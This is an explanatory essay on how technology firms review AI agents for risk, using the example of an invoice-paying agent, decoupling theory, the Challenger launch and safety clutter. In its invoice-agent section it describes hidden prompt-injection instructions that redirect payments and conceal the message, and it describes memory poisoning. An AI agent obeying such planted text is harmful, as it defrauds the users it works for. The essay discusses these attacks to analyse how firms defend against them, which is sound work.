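# Internal risk review of AI agents in technology firms

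## What does internal risk review do, and what is different about an agent?

In an internal risk review, people inside the firm that makes a product examine its risks, before or after release, so that somebody can decide to ship the product, change it or stop it. Technology firms already reviewed products for security and privacy when AI products arrived. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) describe in *Minimum Viable Ethics* how staff working on AI ethics often just added their own checklists to the existing privacy review.

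According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the firm handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. It also gave closer scrutiny to more than 450 cases that it classes as "Sensitive Uses", nearly a quarter of the about 1,900 it has processed since 2019. More than 30% of that year's Sensitive Uses cases involved agents or similar autonomous features. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as browsing, running code or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction.

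### The people in a review

The product team builds the product, and its managers judge it on shipping. Reviewers are employees outside that team whose job is to assess risk: security engineers, privacy specialists, lawyers and, in larger firms, people who work only on AI. When the two sides cannot agree, a senior decision-maker, usually an executive, decides. The board of directors rarely considers individual launches. It sets how much risk the firm will accept and checks whether the review system works. At Microsoft, a council of senior executives meets quarterly on responsible AI, and the people who run the programme regularly brief a board committee.

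Auditors' standard model of this arrangement is the "three lines of defence", and the best-known version comes from a professional body, the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The first line provides the product and manages its risks. The second line, made up of specialists in risk, compliance or security, advises, monitors and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, reports to the board and checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. In 2020 the IIA dropped the word "defence". Radical Compliance's *IIA Unveils New Three Lines Model* attributes the change to critics who thought the word made people focus too much on reducing risk, when companies also have to take some. The current text, one of the IIA's *Statements of Position*, is dated July 8, 2026. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the revision kept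 the core structure.

Product teams are the first line and most reviewers are the second. In the IIA's scheme, the first line remains responsible for the risk even after a review, and the second line is never fully independent of management. A reviewer who objects to a launch is therefore objecting to the people who own the decision, and both usually answer to the same executives. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, counts a legal team as second line only if it has no power to make decisions. On that reading, a reviewer who can block a launch has taken over part of the first line's job.

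It is unclear how well the model works. Schuett cites a 2015 survey in which 75% of internal audit professionals said their organisation followed it, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that firms reward the first line for profit, that the second line is too close to the first, and that reviewers may not realise they see only what the product team chooses to show them. Schuett also found no sign in 2022 that the big technology companies or AI laboratories had adopted the model. The European Union has since written something close to it into its code of practice for the most capable general-purpose AI models (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). A large developer can meet the code's commitment on responsibilities partly by giving the monitoring of risk to an executive who does not also run research or product development.

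### An ordinary launch review

A review normally begins with an intake form, on which the product team describes what it has built. Microsoft's form contains only a few factual questions, and software then assigns the project the requirements for its level of risk. Factual questions are sensible because a team can state accurately whether its product handles health records, but few teams would call their own product dangerous.

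The answers put the product in a risk tier, which determines who examines it and how closely. Most products need only meet a standard list of requirements. At Microsoft, a product goes to the Sensitive Uses team if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

Reviewers then ask what could go wrong, who would be harmed, and what evidence the team has for its answers. The evidence may be documents, test results or the findings of a red team, a group that deliberately attacks a product to find its weaknesses. The review produces a list of required changes, such as removing a feature, asking the user for confirmation, or storing less data.

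The next step is sign-off, in which a named person or body records its approval. The launch should not go ahead without it. Sometimes the team cannot meet a requirement by the launch date and asks for an exception. Someone with authority then approves the launch anyway and takes responsibility for the remaining risk. Microsoft's rules for deploying other companies' AI applications require teams to document that risk and their reasons for proceeding. An exception should also have an expiry date, because otherwise the requirement effectively no longer applies to that product.

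Microsoft has published an account of how one agent, Copilot Cowork, went through these steps. Cowork carries out office tasks, including sending email and arranging meetings, and its ability to act was enough to put it under Sensitive Use review. Reviewers and the red team identified the main risks. The product team ran its own tests and added safeguards, including a rule that the user must approve actions that send or change content. Cowork went to customers in an early-access programme in late March 2026 and to everyone else in June. In a staged release like this, a small, watched group gets the product first, and access widens only if the results are acceptable. The account is Microsoft's own, however. It lists the safeguards that were added but does not mention any request that the product team refused, and Microsoft says that Cowork's resistance to attack was higher without giving a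 figure.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company sells office software to small businesses, and one of its teams has built an agent that reads a worker's email, picks out the invoices and pays them from the employer's bank account. The team reports on the intake form that the product handles financial data, moves money and can act without asking, which puts it in a high risk tier.

Reviewers start with the questions they would ask about any payment software. Where does the company store the emails, and for how long? Which of its staff can read them? Does the bank verify each payment request? If the same invoice arrives twice, does the customer pay twice? An engineer can look up the storage settings, and a tester can send the same invoice twice to see what happens. If the product were a conventional program that paid an invoice whenever its number and amount matched a purchase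 order, the review could almost end here. A reviewer could read the matching rule, and the rule would work the same way months later.

The agent has no such rule to read. What it does with an email depends partly on its permissions, meaning the systems, data and actions it is technically able to use. Say the worker is a bookkeeper who can pay any account up to $20,000, edit suppliers' bank details and delete messages. If the agent inherits her permissions, it can do all of this too, though its task requires only a fraction of that access. Cowork likewise works within its user's existing permissions. Microsoft presents this as a safeguard, and it is one, because the agent cannot reach anything that the user could not. But the bookkeeper's judgement limited how she used her access, and the agent does not inherit that judgement. In joint guidance with other national agencies, the Australian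 Cyber Security Centre advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

The agent's conduct also depends on the text it reads. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, so that the system follows the attacker instead of its user. This works because a language model processes its user's request and a stranger's email as one run of text, and can treat content as a command. Anyone who knows the bookkeeper's address can send the agent text. A fraudster might send an invoice with hidden white text on a white page, saying that the supplier has changed banks and instructing the agent to pay the balance to the new account and then archive the message.

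Testing can measure this risk but cannot get rid of it. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever eliminate such attacks. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* tells security teams and risk owners to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can fully remove. Suppose the invoice agent resists 99% of hostile messages in testing. A fraudster can send 100 emails for almost nothing and, if each attempt is independent, has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of getting at least one through.

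The invoice agent also works for months, keeps notes on suppliers, and changes the inbox and ledger that its next action starts from. A message in March could plant a false note about a supplier's bank account and cause the agent to misdirect a payment in June, when nobody remembers the message. Security researchers call this memory poisoning, and Microsoft's red team now tests for it. Microsoft says that an agent's risk increasingly depends on factors such as its permissions, memory and chains of actions, which makes static assessments less effective. Two weeks of testing before launch would cover only the agent's first two weeks of work, so part of the review has to continue after release.

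Reviewers cannot predict every payment the agent will make, but they can limit the harm from the worst one. They might have the team restrict the agent to suppliers that the customer has already approved, cap each payment at $1,000, and block any change of bank details until a person has telephoned the supplier. They could also have the agent ask the user to approve each payment, but this protects less if the user can give approval in advance. Cowork, for example, does not ask again if the user already gave permission in the original instruction. Under the same rule, a bookkeeper who tells the invoice agent to "pay whatever comes in this month" would have approved the fraudulent invoice before it arrived.

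### Substantive, ceremonial and obstructive review

If the reviewers win those limits and the agent ships with them, the review was substantive, because it lowered risk by changing what the firm released or how. Review is ceremonial when the paperwork is completed but affects no decision. For example, the product team fills in a forty-question form, a reviewer reads and signs it, and the agent launches on the planned date with the bookkeeper's full permissions. Obstructive review delays or blocks work without lowering risk, as when the launch waits six weeks for a specialist to confirm that the agent treats job applicants fairly, although it never handles job applications.

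A review can be both ceremonial and obstructive. If the forty questions take six weeks to clear and the agent then ships unchanged, the review has delayed the launch without making customers any safer.

These labels describe effects, which can be hard to see from outside. A review that ends with no changes may still be substantive, because a product team that knows the reviewers will insist on a payment cap may build one in before they ask. If the agent would have launched on the same day in the same form even after a serious finding, the review was ceremonial, however careful the reviewer was. Obstruction is harder to establish, because a delay is immediately visible in the schedule, while a fraud that the review prevented leaves no record.

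### Why the two sides disagree

Product managers and reviewers can disagree in good faith, though some product managers are surely careless and some reviewers timid. Suppose that the approved-supplier list would take four weeks to build, and that each week of delay costs the company $40,000 in sales, or $160,000 in all. Both sides agree that a large fraud would cost about $4 million, so the list is worth building if it cuts the chance of such a fraud by more than four percentage points. The reviewer believes it would cut the chance from 10% to 2%, a benefit of $320,000. The product manager believes it would cut the chance from 3% to 1%, a benefit of $80,000. Each is right given their own estimates, and because the product is new, nobody has the data to tell whose estimates are better.

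Their jobs also lead them to different estimates. The product manager sees the effects of delay every week, in missed targets and in customers who still pay invoices by hand, sometimes late. The reviewer thinks about harm, which is rare, comes later, and may fall on a customer whose loss doesn't appear in the product team's budget. She also has a personal incentive to be cautious, because colleagues will remember a fraud that followed her approval far longer than a sound product she delayed for a month.

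Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people who work or recently worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees described clashes with product teams over features and deadlines, a lack of authority over the product, and difficulty conveying harms that had not yet happened. They made more progress when they could present a concern as a matter of regulation or product quality. These accounts mostly give the reviewers' side. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) studies product managers who work with generative AI amid high uncertainty, diffuse responsibility and few incentives to take on ethical questions. Even so, about 80% of those surveyed had adopted at least one responsible AI practice, most often one that took little effort and that a person could do alone, such as protecting private data (46.9%) or taking a training course (42.6%). This looks more like people doing what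 their jobs allow than like indifference.

Having a specialist team can itself widen the gap. In interviews for *Privy* (2025), a study of a tool for spotting privacy risks in AI product ideas, one practitioner said that if the outside teams raise no privacy issue, "then we're not responsible for it". The three lines model instead assigns responsibility to the people who build the product. When practitioners in the same study worked through the privacy risks of their own product ideas, 10 of the 24 came away seeing more risks or fewer benefits. So some of the disagreement depends on who has examined the risks, and a firm can narrow it by having the product team examine them first. The rest, in the invoice case, is a dispute over how likely a fraud is when none has happened yet.

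## Why do firms run reviews that change little?

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) gave a reason why firms keep paying for reviews that never change a product. They argued that many organisations adopt departments, job titles and procedures because outsiders expect a properly run organisation to have them. Most theorists of the time assumed that organisations adopted these to help coordinate their work. An organisation that meets outsiders' expectations gains legitimacy, meaning that investors, customers, courts and its own staff accept it as sound. It can then raise money more easily, and it has an answer when someone accuses it of negligence.

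They used safety as an example, writing that a company needs No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anybody enforces them. Managers also commission economic analyses that perhaps nobody reads, and if the plan fails, they can show investors that they followed a prudent procedure. An AI review can serve the same purpose. Customers can learn from Microsoft's yearly count of reviews that the firm has staffed the process, but not how many products the reviews made safer.

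### Keeping the rules away from the work

A firm that adopts a rule for appearance's sake could still follow it, but Meyer and Rowan thought this often goes badly because general rules may not suit specific work. One of their examples is a government curriculum that does not suit the children in the classroom. Rules from different sources also contradict each other. A security reviewer may want complete logs of every email the invoice agent has read, so that investigators can trace an attack, while a privacy reviewer wants the firm to delete those emails within days.

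Meyer and Rowan listed four ways an organisation can respond to a rule that conflicts with its work. It can refuse the rule and look careless. It can obey the rule rigidly and shut itself off from the outsiders it has to deal with. It can admit that the rule is for show, which destroys the legitimacy that the rule was supposed to bring. Or it can promise reform, which concedes that the present arrangement is no good. Organisations tend instead to keep the rule and let the work go on separately, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

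Decoupling looks ordinary to people inside an organization. Managers hand a task to professionals and do not look closely at how they do it. They describe goals as activities, so that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". They do not collect figures on results, because the figures might show that the procedure does not work. A firm decouples its AI review in the same way if it sets a target of reviewing every launch within ten days and never checks how often a review changed a launch.

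Reviews can change little without anyone lying. Meyer and Rowan described a "logic of confidence", in which people assume that everybody else is doing their job properly. The reviewer assumes that the product team filled in the form accurately. The product manager takes the reviewer's signature to mean that someone looked at the agent's permissions, and the executive who approves the launch relies on both of them. Meyer and Rowan insisted that this good faith is "in no way fraudulent". They also noticed that committed staff make things work behind the scenes, often in ways that the rules do not provide for. A reviewer might sign a useless form and then persuade an engineer over lunch to cap the agent's payments. Unlike the ceremonial form, that conversation is a substantive review, but it leaves no record and depends on two people getting on.

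The theory fits best where outsiders cannot judge the result. Meyer and Rowan pointed out that customers can inspect a car, but that it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. Customers of an AI agent find out within weeks whether it pays invoices on time, but cannot see how it would respond to a fraud that nobody has yet attempted. The theory therefore predicts that firms will do real work on the agent's speed and accuracy, and are more likely to let the review of its resistance to attack become ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan proposed tests of their theory but reported no data, and they took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall.

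### How courts came to accept the symbols

Meyer and Rowan's organisations mostly respond to expectations that come from outside, although the two did note that powerful organisations help to write the rules. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, traced how this happened in American employment law. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule* (2011), call the process legal endogeneity, because part of the law's content comes from the organisations that the law is supposed to regulate. It runs in a loop:

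1. Congress passes an ambiguous law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by employers, but it does not define discrimination or say what an employer must do to prevent it.
2. Employers want to show that they comply, so they set up equal-opportunity offices, anti-harassment policies and grievance procedures. The personnel managers and lawyers who design these have a lot of freedom to decide what compliance looks like, and they choose forms that suit the way managers already run the firm.
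3. The structures spread, and people inside firms begin to treat having them as the same thing as treating workers fairly.
4. When a worker sues, the employer's lawyers point to the policy or the grievance procedure. Judges begin by mentioning it, later treat it as relevant, and eventually infer from its existence that the employer did not discriminate, without asking whether it works.
5. Other employers learn from the rulings which structures protect them in court, and build the same ones.

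Edelman and colleagues tested the argument on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures. Krieger, Best and Edelman used the same data in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015) and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such structures uncritically. But a judge who already thinks the worker's case is weak may cite the grievance procedure as a convenient extra reason, in which case the deference did not decide the case. The growth in deference over 35 years is harder to explain that way.

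In 1998 the Supreme Court made these structures part of the law. Under *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, an employer can in some cases avoid liability for a supervisor's harassment by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the worker unreasonably failed to use the procedures it provided. The rule is sensible as far as it goes, since it gives employers a reason to have a complaints procedure, and a procedure that gets results is good evidence of care. But the rule works badly when a court asks only whether the procedure exists.

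If a fraudster got the invoice agent to pay $300,000 into the wrong account and the customer sued, the developer would probably produce the completed, signed review in its defense. The court would reward only developers with substantive reviews if it asked what the reviewer had examined and what the team had changed as a result. But if it accepted the signature as proof of reasonable care, other developers' lawyers would learn how little review is enough, and regulators could start accepting signatures too.

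### Rules that nobody follows and rules that do not help

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell pointed out in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that a firm can follow its rules faithfully and get nothing from them. They call this means–ends decoupling, in which people do what a rule requires but this does not serve the rule's purpose. They distinguish it from policy–practice decoupling, in which people do not do what the rule requires.

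Both problems can affect the same agent. Suppose the firm's policy is that no agent may have more access than its task needs, and that a security reviewer must confirm this before launch. In the policy–practice version, a reviewer with eleven other launches that week approves an invoice agent without opening its settings and misses that it has all of the bookkeeper's permissions. Or the reviewer does check, but two weeks later, after the review has closed, the team lets the agent edit bank details. An internal auditor could find either lapse in an afternoon by comparing the policy with the agent's actual permissions.

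In the means–ends version, the same auditor would find nothing wrong. The team has answered all forty questions truthfully and run the required test, in which the agent resisted 99.5% of 2,000 hostile emails. Every payment needs a click from the user. But the test emails are two years old, and fraudsters have since found more effective ones. The user, a bookkeeper, faces sixty payments a morning and clicks through them as fast as the screen allows. As a result, the customer is barely safer than with no review. To find this out, the firm would have to measure results, for example by sending its own fake invoices to agents already in use and counting how many they pay.

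Bromley and Powell expected this second problem to grow. As demands for accountability and transparency increase, firms find it harder to ignore their own policies, because auditors and journalists can catch them, so they carry out even the policies that have little connection to any goal. The problem is worst where results are hard to observe, and it is expensive, since firms pay for real staff and procedures and keep reforming them in the hope that they will start to work. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) makes the related point that evidence that a company carries out its corporate social responsibility programmes does not establish that they benefit society or the environment.

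Enforcement is a good remedy for only one of these problems. Disciplining teams that add permissions after sign-off will make the practice less common, but enforcing the email test more strictly will lead to more tests against the same old attacks and probably a longer wait before launch.

Some reviews may change little without managers intending it. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, conducted 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some managers were faking it. They knew more about their operations than outsiders did and took advantage of this when it suited them. Others were muddling through, because the people they answered to wanted incompatible things and the managers disagreed about what to do. The two look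 alike from outside. A firm with a weak AI review may have an executive who wants it weak, or it may have security, legal and product teams that each think another team is handling permissions.

### Privacy work in technology firms

The most detailed fieldwork on this question inside technology firms concerns privacy. In *Privacy on the Ground*, the legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reported that chief privacy officers with real authority were pushing their companies to build privacy into new products. In *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Ari Waldman asked whether any of this reached the people who write the code. He interviewed engineers, other technologists, and lawyers who draft privacy notices. He asked what they understood by privacy, whether it came up during product design, how they thought about users, and what contact they had with privacy staff.

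Waldman found that technologists had a narrow idea of privacy, and that it hardly affected their designs. In *Digging deeper into privacy on the ground*, published by the IAPP, the privacy profession's main association, he recalls engineers telling him that privacy was important but that their job was to write code, and they had too much of it to write. He summed up their attitude as "Other people do privacy." Years later, the practitioner in the *Privy* study who felt no responsibility for an issue that outside teams had not raised made much the same point about AI.

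The two accounts are compatible because Bamberger and Mulligan talked to the people who set privacy policy, while Waldman talked to the people who were supposed to carry it out. Sincere policy at the top with indifferent practice below fits Meyer and Rowan's description of decoupling. But such interviews cannot show how common the pattern is, and an engineer who never met the privacy team may have worked on a product the team had already changed.

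Waldman's *Industry Unbound* (2021), based on nearly four years of interviews, surveys and field observation, is more pessimistic. It argues that technology companies have spread a definition of privacy that suits them, and so have enlisted even employees who see themselves as privacy advocates in collecting more data. If everybody at a firm understands privacy as telling users what the firm collects and getting their consent, a conscientious privacy specialist will work hard to make the notice clear, and may do it very well. She is never asked whether the firm should collect the data at all, so she does not feel that she has lost an argument about it.

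Something similar could happen when a firm reviews an agent. If the firm comes to define safe behaviour as asking the user for confirmation, reviewers would argue about the wording of the confirmation box without asking why the agent can change bank details.

Waldman also saw Edelman's loop at work in privacy law. Grover's *Encoding Privacy* summarises the argument that the big privacy laws in Europe and California fail to deliver the protection they promise because companies answer them with symbols of compliance. This is especially relevant to AI because AI reviewers so often started from privacy reviews. The AI ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, for example, added their checklists to an existing privacy review. This fits Meyer and Rowan's 1977 observation that the building blocks of organisations lie "littered around the societal landscape" for anyone to assemble. The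 choice was practical, since the privacy review already reached every product, but it also meant that engineers saw AI review the way they already saw privacy forms.

### The same pattern in AI governance teams

Studies of AI governance staff have since found comparable problems. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes researchers' work with a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI (RAI) processes. The researchers planned to improve its templates, checklists and audits. During 2023 they sat in on three governance team meetings, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist, and interviewed five people. They concluded that better checklists were not the pressing need, because the people meant to use them felt that the process had little to do with them, and some resisted it.

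The study covers one organisation and a small number of interviews, but the researchers watched the meetings themselves, whereas most research on the subject relies on what people say about them afterwards. The complaint in the title is worth taking seriously, because a data scientist who says that responsible AI doesn't apply to her model may be correct about the model. Much of an agent's danger comes from the permissions that somebody else gives it later, so she can be right about her part of the work while nobody examines the whole.

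*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews five years of empirical research and finds both meaningful progress and persistent problems.

### The Challenger launch decision

In all of these cases, somebody did the review badly or did not care about its result. The space shuttle *Challenger* is a harder case for the theory, because NASA's engineers and managers repeatedly examined the part that failed, documented what they found, and approved the launch anyway.

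Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather could keep the rings from sealing. NASA launched the next morning. A joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), set out to study the launch as a case of misconduct, which she judged by whether people had broken rules (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). The presidential commission that investigated the accident had listed several apparent violations. In the archives, she found that staff had done the same things before many earlier flights and that NASA's rules allowed them. Managers who waived a launch restriction, for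 example, were using a formal procedure for doing so. She concluded that the launch was a terrible mistake by people who were following the rules.

Vaughan traced the mistake back through years of flights. The designers had not expected hot gas to reach the O-rings, yet engineers found damage to one after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They formally recorded the problem, studied it, made a fix and judged the remaining risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. They did the same when they found more damage, each time comparing it with what they had accepted before, so the standard fell without anyone deciding to lower it. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers added heat-resistant putty as an extra seal, and NASA came to regard the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept coming back. Vaughan called this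 the normalisation of deviance.

The 24 safe shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if every launch had carried a 4% chance of disaster, which no one would have accepted, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%.

On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA's managers challenged their data, which were poor because O-rings had also been damaged on warm days. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. The engineers had looked at the temperatures of the flights with damage, but nobody had charted them alongside the undamaged flights. When the commission that investigated the accident did so, it found damage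 on all four flights with joint temperatures below 65°F and on only three of the twenty warmer ones.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who opposed the launch, always blamed the managers who overruled them, and the commission also thought the decision process was badly flawed. Vaughan accepted that NASA was under pressure to keep to its schedule, but she argued that the pressure had become part of how people there thought about evidence, so that engineers had to prove a launch was dangerous rather than safe, as originally intended. It is hard to tell how much of the decision this explains, because the accident happened once and every witness testified after it.

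The gap between rules and work that Meyer and Rowan looked for was small at NASA, where the engineers' findings led to repairs. The case is closer to means–ends decoupling, except that the review had probably been useful at first and became less so with every flight it approved. Legitimacy does not explain this drift either. The engineers were learning from experience, as good engineers should, but drew the wrong lesson.

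An agent gives a firm many chances to repeat this, because the product team sees it succeed thousands of times a day. Suppose the invoice agent launches with an understanding that it will never pay an unknown account. In April it does so once in 10,000 payments. The team investigates, adds a filter and records the rate as a known issue. In June the rate is three in 10,000, which reviewers accept because it is close to the known issue and the amounts were small. By September it is eight. Nobody would have approved that rate in March, but each decision has a careful memo behind it, and a reviewer who reads only the last memo will find it reasonable. To see the problem, she would have to compare September's rate with the original promise, which is easier if somebody wrote down before launch what rate would make the firm switch the agent off.

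### When ceremony becomes practice

Critics of the theory have found that organizations sometimes come to follow rules they adopted for show. One of the best-known examples is András Tilcsik's 2010 field study of a government agency in a post-communist country. Under outside pressure, the agency had adopted a formula for allocating its budget. At first, officials kept dividing the money by their own judgement and used the formula for the paperwork. To produce convincing paperwork, the agency hired people with the right training, and these recruits believed in the method. As they grew in number and influence, the agency began to allocate its budget by the formula.

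A technology firm that hires AI safety specialists to reassure its customers takes the same gamble if it wants the review to stay ceremonial. People who choose that career mostly want to make products safer, and some will use whatever authority the job title gives them. But the firm can also change its recruits, as happened with the privacy advocates Waldman studied. A plausible reason for the difference is that Tilcsik's recruits came to hold the jobs that set the budget, while a privacy specialist usually works outside the team that designs the product. Two field studies in such different settings cannot prove this explanation.

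In the second well-known case, the change came from managers. Tim Hallett's 2010 study, summarised in Carrigan's *Inhabited institutionalism* (2020), describes an American elementary school where a new principal applied accountability rules to teachers' classroom work. Meyer and Rowan had expected schools to keep such rules separate from teaching. The rules and the work "recoupled", and the teachers experienced this as "turmoil". Meyer and Rowan had predicted the distress, though not the enforcement. They wrote that inspection lowers morale because it breaks the assumption that everyone is competent and acting in good faith.

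Hallett's finding matters to anyone judging whether a review works. When a firm begins to enforce a permissions policy it has ignored for two years, product teams will complain loudly, and with some justification, because they planned their work around the old practice. They would complain just as loudly about an obstructive review, so complaints alone are little help in telling the two apart.

*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) uses the term "Last Mile" for the gap between a company's AI policies and what its technical teams do. The term comes from logistics, where the final stretch to each customer's door is disproportionately difficult. Much like Waldman, the paper argues that developers comply superficially with requirements that arrive from outside because they do not feel that they own them. It proposes a series of workshops in which in-house experts and a technical team work out together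 how to fit the requirements into the way the team already builds software.

For the invoice agent, that might mean that engineers write the $1,000 payment cap into the payment system instead of asking about it on a form. They would also add an automatic test that blocks any new version of the software without the cap. The cap would then apply even in a week when nobody had time to think about it. Such a test protects only against dangers that somebody has already identified, and engineers can delete it, so a reviewer would need to know when they do.

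## When does review add delay without adding safety?

A ten-minute review done only as a formality would do a product team little harm, but reviews tend to grow. Safety researchers in construction, oil and aviation were asking why long before companies began reviewing AI agents.

According to the safety scientist Sidney Dekker (2014), in *The bureaucratization of safety*, safety bureaucracy has grown faster since the 1970s. Companies began managing safety through specialists, formal rules and managers accountable to their superiors for their units' safety figures. Regulators, insurers, the threat of lawsuits and the use of contractors all encouraged this change, and better data storage made it easier to keep records. Dekker credits the system with benefits, including less harm. But he argues that new safety initiatives achieve less and less, while staff manipulate the numbers and some use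 the rules to expand their own power.

*Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) reviews research on industries where injury rates had stopped falling. One study it cites compared safety programmes and found that written policies, record-keeping and emergency planning yielded little, while support from senior managers, careful handling of subcontractors and worker involvement yielded the most. The review also quotes a 2008 warning from BP that it had "too many risk processes". Two years later, BP's Macondo well blew out and killed 11 people. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show whether the surplus processes contributed to the blowout. Dekker and Pitzer also selected literature relevant to what they already suspected, so their review argues one side.

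### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish two things that people usually confuse. Safety work is what an organisation does mainly to manage safety, such as audits, training and risk assessments. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. Safety work may help prevent injuries, but Rae and Provan think it is mostly a performance. Since an organisation can hardly measure the injuries it has prevented, it offers evidence of its safety work instead.

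This is close to Meyer and Rowan's account of ceremony, but Rae and Provan go further in defending the people who do the safety work. They argue that a company that stopped this work could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and so could not keep operating. A bank may well want to see a completed risk assessment before it lets the invoice agent make payments, so writing one is worth the time even if it prevents no fraud. It is much less clear that the launch should wait while a reviewer polishes the document.

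Rae and Provan distinguish four kinds of safety work, which the blog post *Smoke screen safety* lists before rejecting the division as problematic. Social safety work affirms that people value safety, demonstrated safety work proves safety to outsiders, and administrative safety work sets rules and follows them. Physical safety work changes the conditions in which people do their jobs. For an AI agent, that would mean a payment cap or narrower permissions. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety staff concentrated on the first three kinds and had trouble getting physical changes made, and that many could not say what a given task was for.

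Work of this sort can waste time and also reassure people without good reason. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe safety activities that have this effect, both in past accidents and in daily practice. An executive who has seen forty answered questions may worry less about the invoice agent, even if no answer concerned what the agent can do with the bank account.

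### How procedures pile up

In a 2018 paper, Rae, Provan and their colleagues called the useless part of safety work "safety clutter". They discuss the paper in the podcast episode *What is safety clutter?*. *Safety clutter*, a 2026 study of the construction industry by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, sets out the three mechanisms that the 2018 paper identified. All three are easy to imagine in a technology firm.

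Duplication means doing several things that serve the same purpose. The security, privacy and AI reviewers each ask the invoice team where the agent stores emails, and each needs the answer on a separate form. Generalisation means applying a rule beyond the setting it suits. If the firm requires a fraud assessment for agents that move money, and then extends this to all agents, the team whose agent books meeting rooms must write one too. Over-specification means turning a simple precaution into a detailed procedure. "Test the agent against hostile email" becomes a rule that names the software, the template for the results and the number of messages, and engineers keep following it after attackers have changed their methods.

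These would matter less if firms removed steps as readily as they add them. According to the 2018 paper, they don't because adding a safety task is easier than removing one, and occasions for adding come up far more often. Accidents and outside demands prompt new requirements, but hardly anything prompts an organisation to re-examine the old ones.

Raheemy and colleagues held three day-long discussions with 29 construction safety experts, then spent about 200 hours with crews on 11 building sites. One supervisor described a crew that heard about the same heat hazard in three meetings in one day for a single task. Workers complained that everybody had to repeat training after any accident. "They just add stuff without actually seeing if it works or not," a superintendent said. The researchers found that people do not usually add such steps in bad faith, and that many of the useless ones were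 once sensible answers to real problems.

The risk of blame probably makes it even harder to remove questions from a review. Suppose a reviewer deletes a duplicated question about approved suppliers, and a fraudster later gets through a gap that the question might have exposed. Investigators will find the deletion, with her name and the date, but nobody will investigate the hundreds of hours that product teams spent answering it. She usually cannot prove that the question was useless, because few safety practices have been rigorously evaluated.

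Outside pressure also adds paperwork. Construction firms face overlapping regulations and separate audits by each client, and they write documents to protect themselves from later blame. A software company that sells to banks, hospitals and governments is in much the same position. Each customer can send its own questionnaire, and the easiest way to be ready for all of them is to make every product team answer every question.

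Raheemy and colleagues insist that an activity can contain clutter and still be worthwhile. For example, a useful morning briefing may include ten minutes that nobody needs. They warn that an organisation that cuts too broadly may remove protection along with the clutter. Their study classified the kinds of clutter but did not measure whether removing any of them changed the number of injuries.

In an Australian trial, Logan Water and the contractor Downer examined five of their administrative controls for clutter, according to Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering*. They concluded that they should abandon the cards on which workers recorded that they had stopped to think before a task, and remove generic material from site inductions. They kept work permits, although these attracted a lot of clutter, and looked for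 ways to shorten the written method statements. The same exercise on an AI review would check when the answer to each question last changed a launch.

### Approval from outside the team

Software engineers make a similar argument and have some survey data on it. DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveyed almost 1,000 people, mostly engineers and managers, about how their organisations release software for its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019). Some organisations require a senior manager or a body outside the team, often called a change advisory board, to approve any significant change. Respondents from these organisations were 2.6 times more likely to be among the survey's low performers. Low performers released software between once a month and once every six months, and typically 46–60% of their changes caused a failure that needed fixing, compared with 0–15% in every other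 group.

Approval boards are meant to prevent failures, but the researchers found no evidence that organisations with more formal approval had fewer of them. Their data also supported an explanation of how approval might make things worse. When approval is slow, teams save up their changes and release them in large batches. A large batch does more damage when it goes wrong, and engineers then have to work out which change was responsible.

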